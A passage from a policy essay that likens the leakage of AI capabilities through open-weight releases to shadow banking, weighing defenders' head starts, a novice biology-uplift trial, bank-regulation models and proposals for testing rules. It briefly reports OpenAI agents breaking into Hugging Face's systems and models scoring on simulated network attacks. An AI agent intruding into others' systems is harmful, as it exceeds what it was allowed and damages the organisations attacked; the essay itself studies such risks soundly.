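Extending the head start from four months to twelve helps office networks most, cutting their exposed share by 38 percentage points. The browsers would mostly have been safe with four months, and few hospitals could finish repairs in either period. Measures that delay outside developers, such as limits on their computing power, are therefore most useful where repairs take about as long as the head start.

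The calculation also assumes that repairs begin as soon as the capability appears. If defenders need three months to learn about it and find money and staff, a six-month head start gives them only three months of repairs. If a company keeps a model entirely secret, nobody else can use the head start to prepare. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require large developers to assess the risks of a capability spreading and to share what they learn.

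Biological defences take longer than most software repairs. Vaccines are slow to develop, and getting every seller of made-to-order DNA to check its customers' orders requires at least the sellers' cooperation and probably laws in many countries. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a much better model would not be enough for a defence. They advise governments to restrict the spread of such capabilities early, because delaying it and then adapting may not work.

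Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing. By that reckoning, defenders had more than a year to prepare before GLM-5.2 came out. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it did not check whether the answers were correct or whether someone could follow them in a laboratory.

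### A trial with 153 novices

A model adds danger only if it lets people do harm that they could not do with a search engine and a textbook. Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use leading AI models from mid-2025 or a group that had only the internet. Both groups then worked in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus.

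Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better at four of the five tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

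This trial is much better evidence than a written test, because laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing mistakes. Given its result, the models of mid-2025 probably did not turn most novices into competent virologists. But only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. It also did not test trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

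The trial didn't test later models, which may give better instructions and find a novice's mistakes more reliably. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, OpenAI's o3, a leading hosted model when the trial began, scores 147. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in late January 2026, scores 148. The index doesn't measure biology, but it suggests that open models had roughly caught up with the trial's generation of hosted models before the results were published. New trials would also take time, so a government that waits for their results before preparing may use up the whole head start.

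### Defenders can copy the model too

Leaked capability can be used for defence in a way that shadow banking could not, since a family that lost its home in 2008 could not have protected itself by setting up its own conduit. A hospital threatened by criminals using an open-weight model can run the same model to look for weaknesses in its network. This defensive use matters most to the many organisations that had no access to Mythos Preview.

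Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cisco has also released open-weight models that search code for flaws. A defender who runs an open model doesn't have to send private code to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model during an emergency. Running an open model may also be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Researchers often need the weights to study a model's inner workings or develop better safeguards.

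Copying still doesn't help attackers and defenders equally. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of such releases quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The experience of the open-source volunteers supports Papadatos, since they received free reports from one of the world's strongest models but lacked the time to act on most of them.

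### One weakness is enough

Attackers are often said to have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must repair them all. If a network has 20 serious flaws and its staff have a 95 percent chance of repairing each one, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one remains. By this reasoning, a head start that lets defenders repair most of their flaws may give them little protection.

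But an attacker who gets in usually has many more steps to complete. The simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3 required 32. The best hosted models completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, which is what one would expect if each step succeeded about 99 percent of the time. K3's one success in ten corresponds to about 93 percent. (This treats the steps as independent, which is only roughly true.)

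A defender can therefore do a lot by making one unavoidable step of an attack hard. If a security measure blocks nine in ten attempts at that step, the best models' success rate falls from about 70 percent to 7 percent. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs, because such measures help even when some flaws remain unrepaired. They are a better use of a short head start than trying to find every flaw, though even these changes may be difficult to make on an old hospital network.

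The head start itself may also disappear. AISI warns that its July results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made. A developer outside the regulatory perimeter could reach a dangerous capability first through its own research and might publish it at once.

Toner also notes that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. People could apply it to the copies they have, so defenders would have no head start. She admits that adaptation may also fail if several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, because the same experts and officials would have to deal with all of them. In either case, defenders would have to rely on preparations made before anyone knew exactly what the attack would be.

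## If rules leak, how strict should they be?

Better preparation reduces the harm from leaked capability, but a government still has to decide how strict to make rules that it expects to leak. Economists who have studied the same decision for banks disagree about whether leakage is a reason for looser rules. The answer depends mostly on how much business leaves because of the rule and how much more harm that business does outside the rule's reach, and both factors work differently for AI.

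### When looser bank rules are safer

*Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) argues that a regulator may sometimes do best to relax capital requirements, so that banks have less reason to use the shadow system. In Plantin's model, a bank's debts serve as money because people pay one another with deposits. A bank failure therefore hurts both the depositors and the businesses that expected to sell to them. Shareholders ignore part of this harm, so a regulator limits the bank's borrowing. But the regulator cannot see what the bank sells to money market funds.

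The bank pays a price for this secrecy. It knows more about its loans than the funds do, and a bank with bad loans is always willing to sell. A bank with good loans sells only when it has a profitable use for the cash. Take a claim that pays $1 if the bank's loans are good and nothing if they are bad. Let p be the chance that they are good and q the chance that the bank has a profitable use for cash. In the regulated market, every bank has to sell the same share of its loans, so buyers pay p for the claim. In the unregulated market they pay only

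pq / (1 − p + pq)

If p is 90 percent and q is 50 percent, values invented for illustration, the claim sells for 90 cents in the regulated market and about 82 cents outside it. A bank that needs $9 can sell ten claims in the regulated market or eleven outside it. If the regulator forbids the sale of the ten claims, the bank sells eleven outside the regulated market, and savers carry more risk than before.

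The best-known argument for looser rules, Plantin's, supports them only under some conditions. Plantin finds that the best response depends on how much damage bank failures do. If they do little, the ideal requirement is too light to be worth evading. If they do more, the regulator should relax the requirement until banks stop using the unregulated market. If they do a great deal, it may be better to tighten the requirement as far as possible. Banks that use the unregulated market will then sell everything they can there, but those that stay out will become very safe. This strict policy is better when a bank is unlikely to use the unregulated market at all.

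### When stricter rules still pay

*Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) reaches a different result with a model fitted to US data. In the model, shadow banks are separate firms that exist with or without the rule and compete with ordinary banks for investors' money. Government deposit insurance gives ordinary banks an advantage. Shadow banks borrow more heavily than they otherwise would, partly to offer investors the same return.

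A higher capital requirement has two opposing effects on shadow banks. It shrinks the ordinary banks' advantage, which reduces the pressure on shadow banks to take risks. But it also leads ordinary banks to supply fewer deposits, so savers accept a lower return on shadow banks' debt, and this cheaper debt encourages shadow banks to borrow more. In the fitted model, the second effect is somewhat larger, so shadow banks grow and become slightly riskier. Ordinary banks become much safer, however, and the system as a whole becomes more stable. The best requirement in the model is about 16 percent. Above that, the loss of useful deposits outweighs the benefit of fewer failures.

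This is twice the 8 percent in the earlier conduit example, though the model doesn't assign different risk weights to different loans. It also assumes that both kinds of bank hold the same assets, so it cannot show what happens when the weaker loans move outside the regulated banks, as some did before 2007. Begenau and Landvoigt leave that question to later research.

The two models differ mainly in how they represent shadow banking. In Plantin's model, regulated banks use it to evade their own limits, which makes each dollar riskier. In Begenau and Landvoigt's, much of it would exist without the rule, and the rule also removes a distortion that was making it riskier.

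Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, give a general rule that covers both cases. They treat regulation as a charge on a harmful activity. If the government could charge everyone, the best charge would equal the harm that the activity does to others. If some firms escape, the government should adjust the charge on the rest. In simplified form, the best charge is

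e − L × u

where e is the harm from one unit of regulated activity, u is the harm from one unit of unregulated activity, and L is the number of units that appear outside for each unit the rule removes inside.

Dávila and Walther use mortgage estimates by Buchak and colleagues to calculate that raising banks' capital requirement by one percentage point cuts banks' mortgage investment by 5 percent and raises shadow banks' by 4 percent. If the two groups were the same size, L would be 0.8. Cutting bank lending would then be worthwhile unless a dollar of shadow lending did more than 1.25 times as much harm as a dollar of bank lending. This comparison leaves out the further benefit of banks borrowing less. Dávila and Walther conclude that tightening is still worthwhile unless the rules for banks are already too strict or shadow banks do considerably more harm. But the best rule is looser than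 it would be if the government could regulate everyone.

*Sustainable Shadow Banking* (Ordonez, 2018) treats some shadow banking as useful. Regulators usually know less than a bank about its opportunities, so a blunt limit on risk also prevents some good investments. Banks with those investments gain the most from escaping the limit. Ordonez proposes taxing shadow activity, subsidising regulated activity and letting each bank choose between them. Plantin, summarising an earlier version, says unregulated banking can be better only if the rules are too restrictive and banks outside them worry about their reputations. Concern for reputation did not keep weak loans out of the conduits before 2007.

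### Why the answer changes for AI

Nobody has measured L for AI, and it may not be positive. It is positive for a developer that publishes its weights to escape a rule on hosted models. It is zero for a developer that relies entirely on its own research, and negative for one that copies hosted models, since a rule that slows those models slows the copier too. If L is negative, the formula gives a stricter rule than the harm from hosted models alone would justify.

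Plantin's remedy also works only because banks bring their business back when the regulator relaxes the requirement. Relaxing an AI rule might persuade a developer to keep its next model on its own servers, but it would not bring back weights already published.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A government is considering a rule for hosted models that would prevent 6 units of harm and cost 1 unit in testing and delays. One developer would respond by publishing the weights of a model that it would otherwise have kept on its own servers. The published model would then add 1 unit of harm a year. If this leak lasts T years, the rule's net gain is

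6 − 1 − T = 5 − T

| How long the induced leak lasts | Net gain from the rule |
|---|---|
| No induced leak | 5 |
| 2 years | 3 |
| 5 years | 0 |
| 8 years | −3 |

The rule is the same in every row, and it does good if the leak closes within five years and harm if the leak stays open longer. American bank regulators finalized their lenient treatment of conduits in 2004, and most large banks had to bring conduits back onto their books in January 2010, so that leak lasted a little over five years. It ended because the authorities changed their rules, whereas an AI leak ends only when the published model stops adding harm.

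If the harm instead fades by a constant share each year, as in the earlier recall example, the total harm is 1 divided by that share. At 50 percent a year, the leak does 2 units of harm and the rule has a net benefit of 3. At 10 percent, the leak does 10 units of harm and the rule has a net loss of 5. The rule breaks even at 20 percent. The same rule could therefore be worthwhile if it pushed out a model useful mainly for attacking web browsers, but a mistake if it pushed out one that helped people make pathogens.

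Only induced leakage should count against a rule. Kimi K3 came out when a federal power to block unsafe models was still a proposal, so its release cannot count against that power. Chip controls may be different. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, attributes China's open-weight strategy partly to American export controls. If Ball is right, some Chinese releases are leakage induced by the limits on chips rather than by any safety rule.

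Models that would have appeared anyway can still reduce what a rule achieves. A criminal whom a hosted model refuses may do the same damage with K3. If two-thirds of the harm would still happen this way, the rule prevents 2 units of harm instead of 6, its gain without induced leakage falls from 5 to 1, and it breaks even after one year instead of five. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only about half a year in hacking, so a rule on hosted models has to achieve much of its benefit in that time. Opponents of regulation who cite K3 would have a stronger case if they made this point instead of counting K3 as a cost of the rules.

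### The value of waiting

A government rarely knows how long a leak will last. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. They showed that if useful information is coming, a decision-maker who compares only average costs and benefits will act too soon, because that comparison leaves out the value of keeping both choices open.

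In an invented example, a developer can publish a model's weights now or after a year of tests. Publishing brings a benefit of 10 units if the model proves harmless and a loss of 30 if it proves dangerous. The chance of danger is 20 percent, and waiting a year reduces the benefit by 2 units.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −30 | 2.0 |
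| Test for a year, then publish only if harmless | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Publish now and recall after a year if dangerous | 10 | −5 | 7.0 |

Waiting is more than three times as valuable as publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive average and a simple comparison of harms and benefits would favour it. The developer should wait because it cannot recall the weights once they are published. If it could recall them after a year, with only 5 units of harm done, immediate publication would be the best choice, as the last row shows.

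Waiting is worth much less if the tests are poor at detecting danger, since the developer would give up 2 units and learn little. It is also worth less if a competitor is about to publish something equally capable, because much of the harm would happen anyway.

The same reasoning applies to a rule that might push a developer to publish. Suppose the government in the earlier example thinks that the induced leak is equally likely to last two years or eight. Adopting the rule at once then gains 3 or loses 3, which averages zero. If the government could find out the answer by waiting a year, at a cost of 1 unit of the rule's benefit, it could adopt the rule only in the favourable case. Its average gain would be

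½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × 0 = 1

Adopting the rule now and repealing it later would not work as well as waiting, because the developer would already have published. But if the hosted model did more than 3 units of harm during the delay, waiting would be worse than acting. Some of that harm may be irreversible. The argument is therefore not a general case for postponing regulation.

The Just Security article proposes a sequence for Chinese models that fits this reasoning fairly well. The US government would test the models and publish the results, then develop standards from them and use the evidence to restrict companies that host failing models. The article warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. But people can keep downloading a model while the government gathers evidence, so the tests need to be quick.

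A government may also be able to remove the developer's reason to publish instead of waiting, by requiring the same tests whether the developer hosts the model or releases the weights. In the example, the rule is risky because the developer can avoid the tests by releasing the weights, and this requirement would prevent that.

### Blocking releases, or leaving developers free

The next table applies the example to several policies. It assumes that better defences cost 1 unit and halve every kind of harm. All figures are again invented.

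| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost | Harm added each year | Gain if the leak lasts 2 years | Gain if it lasts 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for hosted models only | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Rule for hosted models and published weights | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better defences, no rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Better defences and a rule for hosted models only | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

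In 2026, Anthropic proposed a power to block leading models that fail safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios. If this power applied only to hosted models, the proposal would belong in the first row, and its value would depend on how long any leak it induced lasted. If it also applied to published weights, an American developer could not escape a failed test by publishing, and the proposal would be closer to the second row. The value of waiting supports the broader version, because nobody can undo publication.

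The revenue-based penalties are a weakness in either case. They would worry a company that sells a lot of AI, but a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue to lose. Anthropic also sells hosted models and would benefit from a law that held back open-weight competitors, which is a good reason for someone else to design the tests but doesn't affect the arithmetic.

David Sacks favours "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers should not need approval to release something. He credits this approach with America's success on the internet and says that the government can address particular risks "in a targeted way". On the figures in the table, having no rule is better than regulating only hosted models if the leak would last eight years, but worse if it would last two. A rule that covers both kinds of release is better than no rule.

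Sacks would probably say that a cost of 1 unit is far too low, because he thinks approval requirements could end the United States' lead over China. The cost would have to rise to 6 to cancel the gain from a rule that induces no leakage. Losing the lead might justify a cost that high, but K3 is weak evidence that a testing requirement would cause that loss, because Moonshot caught up as far as it did with no such requirement in force.

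### Spending on defences instead

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should put most of their effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such restrictions brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective, and a country that had neglected its defences would then suffer more.

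Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. To keep dangerous capabilities from the public, a government would have to control open-weight models as well as hosted ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. The two ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. This is a fair request of anyone who wants the rule in the table's second row, because that rule's only advantage is that it covers more.

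Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have outperformed people at the task for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them widely and had better access than attackers to the systems being tested. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because the older programs could not carry out a long attack by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the arrival of internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that AI may do so again.

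In the example, better defences gain 2 units however long the leak lasts, because they give nobody a reason to publish. They also make a leaky rule safer. A rule for hosted models loses 3 units if the leak lasts eight years, but combining it with better defences breaks even. So resilience and restrictions work better together than as alternatives. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, as they think well-run tests before release could give defenders more time.

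The assumption that 1 unit of spending would halve the harm may be too hopeful. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies would have to improve their defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of coordinating this kind of work. They suspect that politicians find restrictions tempting partly because a president can impose them on a few companies without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's proposal would require a law, so it would avoid that fault, but it would still restrict companies because of harm that other people might do.

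### Keeping weights open

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, an industry letter defended open-weight models. Just Security points out that the letter did not mention China. Stout had made the case for open weights in detail four days earlier. He argues that expensive subscriptions to hosted models cannot protect billions of devices, but that people can run open models locally to detect fraudulent messages or check their computers for signs of an attack.

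In the example, if the published model does 1 unit of harm a year but helps defenders prevent 0.4 units, the leak does only 0.6 units of net harm a year. That harm then takes a little over eight years, instead of five, to cancel out the benefit of a rule for hosted models. If defenders gain more than attackers, the leak is a benefit, and the rule does more good the longer the leak lasts. This would be the AI version of Ordonez's useful shadow banking. It is plausible for models that are good at finding flaws and explaining repairs, but much less so for models that help make a pathogen, because that help gives defenders little they can use quickly.

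Stout thinks governments should focus on the companies that provide access to models. A developer can see suspicious accounts and unusual patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so it can probably prevent large-scale distillation at the lowest cost. He worries that a ban on open models would protect the leading laboratories from the consequences of their weak security and give them less reason to improve it.

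This kind of security requirement works well in the example because it makes copying harder without giving a developer much reason to publish. But it doesn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model through its own research and then releasing it. Waiting is most valuable before such a release, and a general defence of openness is not an argument against waiting, because a developer can support open weights and still test a particular model before publishing it.

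Stout reports that Ball also criticises open-weight models as "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage companies from paying for the next advance. Stout replies that the free operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows and became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. If Ball is right, an induced leak might slow the leading developers as well as spread their abilities. That slowdown would be bad for people who want faster progress but good for people who want more time to prepare.

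### Regulating companies instead of models

Before joining the White House, Ball proposed a different way to decide which companies the rules cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems.

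They object to rules that depend on the computing used to train a particular model. One example is SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That September OpenAI introduced o1, which improved its answers by using more computing power to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold.

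It is also difficult to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether to count computing used to generate training data or to repeat part of a training run that failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies could exploit such choices to keep a model just under the threshold, and that regulators would then have to investigate their training methods in detail.

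A rule that applies to the whole company removes the incentive to redesign a model to escape it. If the company's duties also cover everything it releases, publishing the weights offers no escape either (second row of the table). Bank regulators did something similar when they made banks count the conduits they controlled as part of the bank. The comparison also suggests that a large AI company might move its open-weight work into a separate affiliate, so the law would have to count affiliates together, as the conduit rules eventually did.

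Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom to regulate but do not commit to particular duties, so they leave open how strict the rules should be. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that cheaply distils a leading model or improves one that is already public. If the company would have done this without the rule, its model would not be induced leakage, but it would still limit what the rule could achieve.

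No American threshold, whether for models or companies, binds a developer that operates entirely abroad. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that competing governments must trade off the risk that companies exploit differences between countries' rules against the risk that those rules fragment. He expects some pressure for common rules among groups of countries with similar interests. A group that included the United States and Europe would make it harder for an American developer to avoid the consequences of a failed test by publishing from London or Paris.
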